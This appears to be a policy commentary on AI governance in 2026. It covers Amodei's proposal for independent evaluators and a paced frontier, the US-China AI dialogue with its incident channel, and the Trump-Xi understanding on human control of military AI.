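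On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

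Amodei's order is sensible, since American companies are one another's closest rivals and could slow down together for a while before China drew level. However, the presence of evaluators doesn't slow development. Coordination between companies would slow it, but no company had committed to that. President Trump was not persuaded. Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times report of 14 September in which he said a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI.

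VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November warning against a "handover" of society to AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called for a pause in advanced AI development. Trump had said at a summit in China the week before that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but that AI had some bad elements and "we have to be careful".

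His administration has nevertheless begun to talk to Beijing. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States in September (聯合新聞網, Taiwan, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). They agreed to create a channel for communicating about major AI incidents. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, but their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House did announce a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 26 September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

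Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that they hoped to deal with specific questions in November. 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints its list of possible topics:

- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly and in how much detail
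- how to bring more countries into the discussion

A reporting channel is of little use if the two sides define a serious incident differently. Bessent described similar aims on the American side. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri, the legal scholar who criticised "Regulation Sacrifice", went further and suggested that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

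Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions AI makes, and not to let AI carry out major military actions by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him saying the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He said American laboratories still had to keep their lead.

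The understanding is welcome but limited. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained which military actions count as major or how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. The understanding also covers only the use of AI in war, so it would not slow AI development.

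In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting American chips abroad. The two policies are compatible if Washington wants both to avoid accidents and to stay ahead. They may look less consistent to Beijing, since the United States is asking for cooperation on safety while trying to widen its lead.

The two governments set the second round of the dialogue for 27 November. Even if it went ahead as planned, any agreement on the topics officials had named beforehand would not limit how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel could still be useful. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled, and did not agree to limit any missiles until 1972.
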